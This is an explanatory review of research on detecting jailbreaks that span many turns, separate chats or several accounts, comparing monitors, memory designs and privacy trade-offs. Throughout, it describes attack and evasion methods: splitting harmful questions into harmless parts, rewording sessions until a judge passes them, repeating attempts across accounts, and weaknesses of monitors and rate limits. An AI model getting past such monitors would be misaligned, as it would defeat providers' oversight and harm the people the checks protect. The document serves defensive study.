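The result is weaker evidence on whether to judge whole conversations or single messages, because none of the competing systems judged each message alone. The closest was Llama 3.3 70B, which received only the last four messages and caught 36% of jailbreaks. A more useful comparison kept the first stage and replaced the second with a simple average of the message summaries. Recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false positives rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, so the way a detector combines messages evidently matters a great deal.

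The test also doesn't show that the detector would flag a conversation before the chatbot gave a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues removed the chatbot's final reply, and the detector then gave one verdict on the whole conversation. But they labelled a conversation as a jailbreak if any reply was harmful, so the remaining text could still contain a harmful answer.

### Detecting an attack before the answer

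*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how early a detector raises an alarm. Its "detection lead" is the turn number of the model's first harmful reply minus the turn number of the detector's first alarm. A lead of zero is just in time, because the detector runs before the model replies. A negative lead means that the user received a harmful answer before the alarm.

SafeDream estimates the risk from the internal activity of a language model and adds up weak signs over the conversation. Its running total after turn t is

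G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

Here Λ_t is the evidence of risk from the current turn, on a logarithmic scale, and κ is the average for harmless conversations. If the alarm level is 3, three turns in a row that each exceed the average by 1 will trigger the alarm, although none would alone. In a harmless chat, a turn that exceeds the average by 1 is usually followed by one below it, and the total falls back towards zero. When the total is high but still below the alarm level, SafeDream also simulates how the chat might continue with hostile messages and with harmless ones, and raises an early alarm if the two outcomes differ enough.

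On three sets of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns. Five guards that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07, so on average they were too late. SafeDream wrongly flagged 7% to 8% of harmless conversations and the guards 12% to 24%, so its earlier warnings didn't come from raising more false alarms. But SafeDream was trained on other conversations from the same collections, which gives it an advantage over ready-made guards. TARS, a model retrained to resist attacks, had leads of 0.31 to 0.55 turns and raised fewer false alarms than SafeDream on all three sets. Some of SafeDream's extra warning time over TARS may therefore come from flagging conversations more readily.

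### A guarantee, and what it leaves out

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) chooses the threshold to stop a given share of attacks. A classifier scores the conversation after every turn, and Conf-Guard ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, an operator collects n malicious conversations and marks where each one first produces an unsafe reply. To stop a share γ of attacks, the operator picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least γ(n + 1)/n of the collected attacks in time. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the minimum is 91.5%, which rounds up to 55 attacks. The small margin above 90% allows for the limited sample.

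With probability at least γ, Conf-Guard then stops a new attack before the user sees an unsafe reply. This is called a conformal guarantee, and it holds for any classifier because a worse one leads to a stricter threshold. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of malicious example conversations. For a 99% target, the minimum is 99, because with fewer, the only rule that satisfies the formula is to end every conversation immediately.

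The guarantee assumes that the conversations are exchangeable, meaning that a new attack comes from the same mixture as the collected ones. It still applies if attackers adapt within a conversation, but not if they adopt methods missing from the collection. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the target share still held in most but not all cases.

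Conf-Guard's guarantee covers a single conversation, but a persistent user can start many. If Conf-Guard stops 95% of attacks and the user's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 conversations succeeds is 64%.

The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded when Conf-Guard wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. Attacks written by a language model succeeded between 3% and 13% of the time. Attacks written by people succeeded 20% of the time against a model with its normal safety training and 47% of the time against one the researchers had instructed to comply.

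### When more history makes detection worse

The same experiments contain one of the cleanest comparisons between judging a turn and judging a conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the same conversations with and without the earlier turns, and adjusted it each time to end 5% of harmless conversations. These are the shares of attacks that got through when it checked the model's replies:

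| Attacks | Target model | Current turn only | With earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Normal | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Written by people | Told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Written by Gemini | Normal | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Written by Gemini | Told to comply | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Written by GPT | Normal | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| Written by GPT | Told to comply | 28.4% | 59.1% |

Including conversation history made the classifier much worse on the automated attacks and hardly changed its results on the human ones. The pattern was similar when it checked users' prompts before the model replied. In that test, history reduced the share of human attacks that got through by 2 to 3 points, but judging by the percentages, each set probably had only about 90 attacks, so the difference is two or three conversations. Conf-Guard's additional score, which measures how unusual the latest message or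 reply is compared with harmless ones, is calculated without earlier turns.

This agrees with the September 2026 study by Sheta and colleagues, whose detector also did best on single messages. The detector runs before the model answers. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then compares this direction with the one that known unsafe prompts produce.

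Scoring each user message separately caught 51% of 537 human-written attacks, while scoring all the messages together caught 32%. Both figures are at a false-positive rate of 10%, measured on 2,000 harmless conversations of similar length. Separate scoring was also better in conversations with seven or more user messages, where a long history should have helped most. On the second model, Qwen2.5, scoring the messages together did slightly better overall, but separate scoring still caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate (14.5% against 9.7%), though neither would be much use in practice.

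The detector did even worse on 149 successful attacks that escalated gradually. Scoring single messages was no better than chance, and scoring longer stretches of conversation ranked the attacks less dangerous than ordinary chats. In these attacks, the user's messages stay mild and the harmful content appears in the model's reply, which this detector doesn't take as input. Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to correct for harmless context, but none improved on the original method.

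Including earlier messages can help when an attack depends on them. Qiu and Li tested a second detector, which compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples, on attacks that spread coded instructions over several turns. Given only the current turn, it missed 6.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations. Given all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22%, which is still too many for the detector to be usable. The comparison may favor the full history, because the threshold was again set using complete prompts, which resemble an accumulated history more than they resemble a single turn.

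These results are compatible. Earlier messages help a detector if they contain part of the harmful request and the detector can connect the parts. If the earlier messages are mostly irrelevant, they dilute the warning signs.

Long conversations make it harder to choose which text a detector should read. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the last 24 messages, counting both sides, so in a longer chat it loses an aim that the user stated at the beginning. An alternative is to compress the history, as Kim (2026) did in *Defensive M2S* by training safety classifiers on conversations rewritten as single, shorter messages. The best version needed 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231 and caught 93.8% of attacks. That recall figure alone is weak evidence that the detector works well, though, because a detector that flagged every conversation would catch every attack.

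### Topic drift and artificial conversations

Ordinary conversations often drift from their opening subject, so drift alone may not reveal an attack. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested this with artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless chats on matching topics. Topic drift alone had an AUROC of 0.55, meaning it had a 55% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless chat, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold that caught 90% of attacks also flagged two-thirds of the harmless chats.

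The average hides large differences between the three kinds of attack. Drift separated two of them from harmless chats almost perfectly, but for the third it ranked every harmless chat above every attack. Real conversations are unlikely to divide so neatly, so drift probably reflected regularities in the templates used to generate the test.

Other artificial tests are easier still. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations, every attack has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one. A program that only counts messages would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3's AUROC was about 1.0 on their own artificial conversations but fell to 0.695 on attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, a similar classifier, stayed at 0.997. However, the attacks and the harmless chats in this second test came from different collections, so a detector might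 partly be recognizing the source.

Artificial harmless chats can be as misleading in tests as artificial attacks. Sheta and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.98 when it had to tell attacks from polished chats that a language model had written about cooking, travel and similar subjects. When real chats replaced the polished ones and the attacks stayed the same, the AUROC fell to 0.76. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak templates or role-play, so a few of the false alarms may have been justified. Sheta and colleagues kept these chats because a deployed detector would encounter them too.

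### Which comparisons are fair

To test whether judging whole conversations works better than judging each message, a study should run both methods on the same conversations, at the same false-positive rate per conversation. It should count an attack as stopped only if the alarm comes before the harmful answer. The harmless conversations should be real, and similar to the attacks in length and subject. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

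| Study | Both approaches on the same conversations? | Equal false-positive rates? | Alarm before the harmful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | No, separate red-teaming campaigns | Roughly, both set to refuse 0.1% of a public chat collection | Can stop the answer partway |
| Hu and colleagues | No version judged each message alone | No | Not measured |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes, but with different detectors | No, though the per-turn guards had more false alarms | Yes, on average |
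| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with the same classifier | Yes, at 5% | Yes, before the user sees it |
| Sheta and colleagues | Yes, with the same detector | Yes, at 10% | Yes, before the model writes it |
| Qiu and Li | Yes, with the same detector | No, but history reduced both kinds of error | Not measured |

Zhang et al. and Sheta et al. ran the fairest tests, and in both, adding the conversation history usually made detection worse. But both gave long histories to detectors designed mainly for short inputs. Hu et al. designed their detector for conversations but never tested a version that judged each message alone. Someone could settle much of the question by training the Hu et al. detector twice on the same data, once with single messages and once with whole conversations, and comparing the two versions under the conditions above.

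## Linking one user's separate chats

A detector that reads a whole conversation still has no access to what the same user asked in another. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the explosion outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself just before his rented Tesla Cybertruck blew up, and seven people had minor injuries.

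Livelsberger used ChatGPT to look for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The local sheriff also mentioned questions about the amount of explosives needed, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously. Some of these topics are worrying in themselves, but many people ask about fireworks laws or ammunition. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

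Livelsberger's case shows that a set of questions can reveal more than any one of them, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor needs to link separate chats. He made the queries on 27 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and TechSpot reports that they took about an hour. These reports don't establish whether he used one chat or several, so a monitor that read one conversation at a time might have seen all the queries.

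### How much an attacker gains by splitting a task

Brown and colleagues built a test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, to measure what an attacker gains from decomposition. They needed questions that a strong model could answer but would refuse, and that a weak model without safeguards couldn't answer. If the weak model could answer them, the attacker would have no reason to use the strong one.

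They started with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more harmful. From 4,800 candidates, they kept the 4,042 for which three capable models agreed on the answer, then narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude models refused. Finally, they removed the questions that weak models could answer, which left about 1% of the candidates, with 50 questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. They used the agreed answers as the answer key, so some of those answers could be wrong.

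Each attack could call the target model up to 12 times per question. In the decomposition attacks, a weak model split each biology question into harmless-looking parts, the target answered them, and the weak model used the replies to choose an option. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time. Four jailbreak methods scored between 1.3% and 18.7%. Decomposition scored 45.3%, or 50.6% with a weak model trained to split questions better. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts.

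These scores exaggerate the difference between decomposition and jailbreaks. When GPT-5 refuses a jailbreak, the refusal counts as a wrong answer, but in decomposition the weak model can still pick an option even if GPT-5 refuses every part. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, more than any of the jailbreaks scored. A better measure of GPT-5's contribution is the gain over the weak model alone, which scored close to guessing. That gain is roughly 20 to 26 percentage points, which still shows a serious weakness in a model that refuses almost every direct question.

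Decomposition offered no advantage over the best jailbreak on models that refused less. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked directly, about 82% with decomposition, and 86% with the best jailbreak. As models get better at refusing direct requests, attackers therefore have more reason to split them up, which gives providers more reason to look at a user's history.

### Four kinds of memory

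Suppose the bookshop's impatient reader asks on Monday where the butler was at midnight, sends 150 messages about other things, and on Friday opens a new chat to ask who owned the knife. A monitor could connect the two questions in several ways.

A *window* keeps the most recent messages, say the last 100, and gives them all to a classifier. Older messages drop out, so by Friday the classifier no longer receives the question about the butler.

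A *buffer* scores each message for how suspicious it looks and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, say 30. The butler question stays only if it scored high enough on Monday, before anything connected it to the knife.

*Retrieval* stores all the messages and searches them when a new one arrives. The question about the knife triggers a search for earlier questions that could serve the same aim. If the search finds the earlier question about the butler, a classifier judges the two together.

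With *written notes*, a language model summarizes a worrying chat in a sentence or two, such as "The user has been trying to identify the murderer." The chatbot can read the note in later chats, even if the provider has deleted the original messages.

| Memory | What the provider stores | When the system decides what matters | How it can lose the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Recent messages | Never, since it keeps everything recent | Many harmless messages push out older ones |
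| Buffer | The most suspicious messages | When each message arrives | A harmful part looks harmless at the time |
| Retrieval | All messages in the retention period | When a later message arrives | The search returns the wrong messages |
| Written notes | Short summaries | At or after the worrying chat | The model writes no note, or a wrong one |

Retrieval has an advantage against tasks split across chats, because the provider can interpret an earlier question in light of a later one. But the provider has to store far more of what people type.

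### Windows and buffers

Brown and colleagues first tested how well a detector could identify the parts of a harmful question one at a time, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

They then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries and tried to identify the harmful users. A window of fewer than 100 queries worked well when half of a user's queries were harmful. It failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless queries, which filled the window. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries worked better in that case. With the buffer, Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 on single prompts. The tuned version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Brown and colleagues attribute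 the difference to the larger model being better at reasoning over several queries at once.

Precision still fell when harmful queries made up a small share of a user's traffic, so a larger share of the flagged users were harmless. This is partly because the buffer relies on a score for each message alone. Suppose a user has sent 400 queries, of which 20 are harmful. At an AUC of 0.76, the average harmful query would rank below 24% of the 380 harmless ones, or about 91. A buffer that holds 30 queries would probably miss many of the 20 harmful ones.

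A simpler system could average the scores over each user's whole history. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and 20 of a user's 100 queries are harmful, averaging would raise the AUC from 0.76 for single queries to about 0.92 for users. A buffer should at least beat 0.92. Averaging would do worse on real traffic, though, because some harmless users, such as microbiologists, would have high averages for innocent reasons. Brown and colleagues' test didn't include such differences because its harmless users all drew their queries from the same pool.

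Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a buffer of 50 user messages with two alternatives, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge each time. One alternative judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any looked harmful. The other read the full log of the user's messages. The test had 26 attacks on AI agents doing business tasks, such as customer support, and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks.

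Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. A stronger model reworded the sessions that the first judge had flagged, until they passed where possible. It kept details that linked the sessions, such as file names.

| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Hard harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
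| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the original attacks, linking sessions didn't improve detection, because judging each session separately already caught every attack. But the buffer reduced false alarms from 12 of the 28 harmless cases to three. On the reworded attacks, the buffer also caught more. Judging sessions separately was bound to do worse there, since the rewording targeted that method. But judging the full log worked just as badly, although the log contained all the connecting details and fitted within the model's input limit. This agrees with the finding from single conversations that irrelevant text can hide the evidence.

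The test is small, and the results for the buffer and the full log differ by only six attacks on the reworded set. The study also used judges from only one model family. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which has a commercial interest in such monitors.

A monitor can also record what a user has obtained instead of which messages looked suspicious. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components of each type of attack in advance, and a language model marks which of them appear in the AI system's replies. The marks accumulate across sessions under the user's account, and the monitor raises an alarm once they cover enough of any one attack. A false excuse matters less here because the monitor ignores the user's stated reason for asking.

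In 336 test cases, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0% and the checklist 75.0%, with precision of about 95% for all three. If half the cases were attacks, the checklist caught about five more than the buffer. Some of the cases labeled harmless were failed attacks, so flagging them counted as an error, even though a provider would probably want to know about the users behind them.

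The checklist did better than the buffer when an attacker repeated messages. With 20 or more copies of one session's messages in the history, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to about 44%, because the copies displaced other evidence. The checklist's recall fell less, from 73% to 66%, because it counts a repeated component only once. A user who keeps rewording one request could unintentionally fill a buffer in the same way. Merging near-duplicates before filling the buffer might solve this. The checklist, however, can only detect attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

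### Searching for a shared purpose

Most text search systems rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message. Messages with similar wording or subjects get similar numbers. This works well for finding documents, but the parts of a split task often have different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about the security features of concert tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale websites. The questions have little in common as text, but together they could help someone sell fake tickets.

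The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a fan who wants to avoid buying a fake ticket may ask about security features in almost the same words as the forger.

Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to place questions from the same task close together, using pairs from one task as matches and questions from other tasks as mismatches. To test it, they took one question at a time and used the model to search for the others from its task. It found 77% of these in its first ten results, compared with 72% for the best general-purpose retriever, a model more than 25 times its size. When another model had reworded the questions, the figures fell to 65% and 59%.

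The retriever then passed its results to a separate language model, the guard, which judged whether the questions served a harmful task. With Qwen3-8B as the guard, recall rose from 52% with one retrieved question to 74% with five, and precision stayed at about 91%. These results don't include a case with no retrieved questions, so they don't show the full difference between using history and judging a question alone.

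The number of retrieved questions and the choice of guard affected recall more than the choice of retriever did. Retrieving five questions instead of one raised recall by 22 percentage points. With five retrieved questions, recall ranged from 59% to 77% depending on the guard. With Qwen3-8B as the guard, it ranged only from 68% to 74% depending on the retriever. Even when the researchers supplied five questions from the same task, Qwen3-8B missed 23% of the harmful tasks. Perfect retrieval would therefore leave many attacks undetected unless the guard also improved.

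Liao and colleagues also hid the questions among 50,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With only these messages added, the top result still came from the right task about 96% of the time. Adding questions with similar meanings but different aims cut this to 77%. In the hardest version, the top result was right for 88% to 96% of questions from harmless tasks, depending on the retriever, but for only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful ones.

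A search limited to one person's history would cover far fewer than 50,000 messages. But people return to the same interests, so a larger share of those messages could be easy to confuse with one another. A retired chemist might ask hundreds of chemistry questions for dozens of unrelated reasons, and the search could pick out a few that together look like a plan.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT already uses written notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI announced them in May 2026, together with the training described earlier. When a chat contains signs of distress or possible harmful intent, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short, factual note about it. The notes cover only rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are temporary and separate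 from the memory that personalizes replies.

If a later request looks innocent but the summary of an earlier chat suggests it could be harmful, ChatGPT can refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. The summary can help ChatGPT track intent across chats, even if the user never repeats what they disclosed.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult invented cases. It tested the cases involving separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but the size of each improvement limits how high they could have been. A rate that improved by 52%, for example, can't have started above 66%, because 66% × 1.52 is about 100%.

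| Test | Subject | Improvement in safe responses | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Separate conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Separate conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rates must have been lower still. Either way, before the updates, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the cases that involved harm to others and spanned separate conversations. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The number of remaining failures is unknown. The results also combine the effect of the notes with the effect of training the model to use them.

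Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the notes had a slight flaw and scored 4, or that one in six was badly wrong and scored 1 while the rest were perfect. The second would be much more serious for a record that affects how ChatGPT treats someone in a crisis. A count of notes with a serious error would be more useful than the average.

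The closest independent test examined a related feature, alerts to parents. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported results from more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts reached the parents. ChatGPT could write a safety summary without alerting anyone, so this doesn't show that the summaries fail, but it is a reason for outside tests of them as well.

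Testers could use the design suggested earlier for self-harm safeguards, with a disclosure in one chat and an ambiguous request in another. Repeating the request after a day, a week and a month would show how long the protection lasts. Testers should also include people who have mentioned suicide for other reasons, such as bereaved relatives and nurses, to measure how often a note makes ChatGPT needlessly cautious.

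### Privacy and retention

Each kind of memory creates a different privacy risk. Retrieval requires the provider to keep the most text, including messages unrelated to safety. A buffer keeps less, but it keeps the messages that look worst out of context, so a crime writer's file could contain only passages about murder. Notes contain the least text, but they may record a conclusion about someone's mental health that the person never expected to be written down. Anyone who gained access to the notes could also read them far more quickly than the original chats.

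Businesses have objected to such records because their prompts can contain client files or trade secrets. Many have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI provider deletes prompts and replies after processing them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

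Anthropic gives Best-of-N jailbreaking, described earlier, as one example. A monitor that deletes each request after judging it can't count a user's attempts. Anthropic also says that none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. It later said it would soften the retention rule by letting companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

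OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar arrangement called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests. The data stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but can't read the messages. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to share the content with OpenAI in an appeal.

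This protects honest customers well, but it makes mistakes harder for OpenAI to find, because its staff can't check an alert against the messages unless the customer agrees. In the announcement, OpenAI also doesn't explain what would prevent a malicious customer from deleting the history the system needs. The privacy promise has exceptions, too. Under its developer terms, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for certain models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it.

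None of this applies to people on personal ChatGPT plans, whose data settings stay the same. They are also the people most likely to confide in ChatGPT about their mental health. A business can negotiate who holds its data, but OpenAI's post on safety summaries doesn't mention any way for a user to read, correct or delete one.

A short retention period limits the damage from a leak and would be long enough for many cases. Livelsberger's reported queries came five days before the explosion, so a 30-day record would have covered all of them. But a patient attacker could spread the parts of a task over several months, and a 30-day record would never contain them all.

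### Mistaken notes and shared accounts

A mistake in a note can affect every conversation until the note expires, while a mistake in a reply affects only one. Suppose a user drafts a story whose narrator plans to kill his brother, and the note records this as the user's own plan. A week later, ChatGPT might respond warily when the user asks about a brother's allergies. If the provider has deleted the story, nobody can show that the note was wrong.

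Good notes would separate what the user wrote from what the model inferred. "The user asked for a story about a man who kills his brother" is much safer to keep than "The user may want to harm his brother." The notes could also record any corrections the user made. A later chat can't recover context that the notes leave out, so if a note is ambiguous, a reasonable chatbot would ask the user a question before refusing.

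All four kinds of memory rely on each account having only one user. But families share accounts, and a note about a teenager's suicidal thoughts could make ChatGPT more careful when a parent asks about medication, which might be helpful. If the reply mentions the earlier chat, however, the parent learns what the teenager disclosed. A similar disclosure could be dangerous between partners in an abusive relationship. The chatbot can avoid this by using the note without referring to it, but then the other person gets refusals they can't understand.

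Shared accounts also produce false alarms, especially in systems that add up evidence and never remove it. For example, a checklist might raise an alarm when an account has obtained three particular components, each of which 5% of people obtain for innocent reasons. If the three are independent, one person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of obtaining all of them. If 50 people in an office share an account, each component has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, and the chance of all three appearing is 79%.

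Expiry dates would help, because old components would no longer count. A separate identifier for each person would help more, but the provider or the employer would have to know who is typing. It also wouldn't help against a user who deliberately splits a task among several accounts, each with a short, innocent history.

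## Detecting repeated attempts across many accounts

When a user switches between accounts, the provider has to search all users' traffic for related requests. The simplest clue is volume, because automated attacks need many attempts.

### What query rate reveals and misses

An automated search may send thousands of variations on one request, often within minutes. The Best-of-N experiments used up to 10,000 versions of each request. That is far more than a person would type by hand, so even a simple counter would detect them if they came from one account.

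A person who rewords a refused question twice a day for five days makes only ten attempts, and may send fewer messages than an ordinary user planning a holiday. Yet in the worked example of attempt counts, ten attempts were enough to succeed for 41% of requests.

A rate limit caps the number of messages an account can send in a given period. It slows repeated attempts without making any one of them less likely to succeed. In the same example, getting 95% of requests answered took about 6,600 attempts at each. At 100 messages a day, one account would need 66 days to make that many attempts at one request, but 66 accounts would need only a day. That limit would also be far too strict for a programmer whose coding agent sends thousands of messages, and it would not stop someone who makes ten attempts in a week.

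A provider could instead limit the number of refused requests, since most honest users get few refusals. But a strict limit would also lock out some people whom the model had refused by mistake.

### From images to text

The idea of detecting the attacker's search itself comes from research on image classifiers. A very slight change to a picture can often make a classifier mislabel it. To find a change that works, an attacker sends many near-copies of the picture and observes how the classifier labels each one.

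In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that kept a history of each account's images. It converted every image into 256 numbers, then measured the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar ones in the account's history. If the average fell below a threshold, the service would cancel the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

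One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to fool the classifier and set off the detector 288 times, so the attacker would have used up roughly 288 accounts. The detector caught the attack once every 51 queries, which is close to its maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues adapted to avoid detection still set it off 97 times. An ordinary rate limit would have been much less of an obstacle, since Google's image service then allowed 1,800 queries a minute, enough to finish the standard attack in about eight minutes.

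The number of accounts an attacker needs is a useful measure of an attack's difficulty only if accounts are hard to create, for example because each needs a valid payment card or phone number. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that banned attackers would continue from other accounts and internet addresses. Their detector therefore compared each image with recent images from all users, and rejected suspicious queries instead of relying on bans. It detected most types of attack within two to six queries. Rejecting every detected query cut the attacks' success rate to zero, while persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the earlier detector.

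Blacklight could be strict because harmless users rarely send nearly identical images. It was designed to clear its records every day or two to save storage, which is long enough to catch a script but not a person who comes back the following week.

Text is harder to compare because an attacker can reword a request freely, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) explains. A detector therefore has to compare meanings. Harmless users also send similar requests. In two examples from *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask about the same problem, and a company's software sends one template from several accounts. So a text monitor has to find similar requests and then judge whether the group is harmful.

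### How an online clustering monitor works

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, presented such a monitor in May 2026. They designed it for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. It processes each request as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for how suspicious they look.
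2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. It qualifies for review once enough of them exceed a minimum score and the highest scores add up to more than a set total.
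5. A second language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones, and decides whether to allow it. This happens only if the cluster qualifies for review, or if the new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright.

Suppose a cluster is reviewed when three requests score above 0.4 and their scores total more than 1.5. Requests from three accounts scoring 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 would trigger a review, although none would justify a refusal on its own. The per-user buffers discussed earlier accumulate evidence in a similar way, but only within one account.

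Brown and colleagues instruct the second model to treat a warning sign that appears in several sessions as stronger evidence than one repeated within a single session. They also tell it not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities, since security staff discuss them routinely.

Comparing each new request with clusters instead of individual conversations saves a lot of computation. Suppose the provider has stored a million conversations, grouped into 5,000 clusters. The monitor then makes 5,000 comparisons per request. Checking the request against every conversation would take a million comparisons, and regrouping all the conversations each time would take about 500 billion.

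Specialized search indexes can find close matches without checking every record, so a full search needn't be as slow as this suggests. But a search only returns similar conversations, while a cluster also records how much suspicious activity has built up around one subject.

### How much the monitor improves detection

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one AI model divides a hacking exercise among copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy works in a separate account and receives only a fragment of the task. The model in charge solved none of ten hard exercises alone but 37% of them with the copies' help, so the attack was a realistic threat.

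A standard monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks at modest false-positive rates, but it caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation.

The researchers then hid the distributed attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from collections of coding-agent and web-chat traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to judge requests.

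| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

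Linking accounts clearly helped. At the same false-positive rate, the clustering monitor caught 11 percentage points more attacks than the standard monitor, and it wrongly refused about half as many harmless conversations when both were set to catch 85% of attacks. The gain is much smaller than the 20% figure might suggest, because the standard monitor did far better in this test. One likely reason is that an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so even a weak monitor had many chances to catch a long attack.

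The clustering monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2. But the researchers counted each missed attack as detected at its last step, so part of the improvement may come from catching more attacks rather than catching them sooner.

For about 99% of requests, the extra delay was negligible because they never reached the second model.

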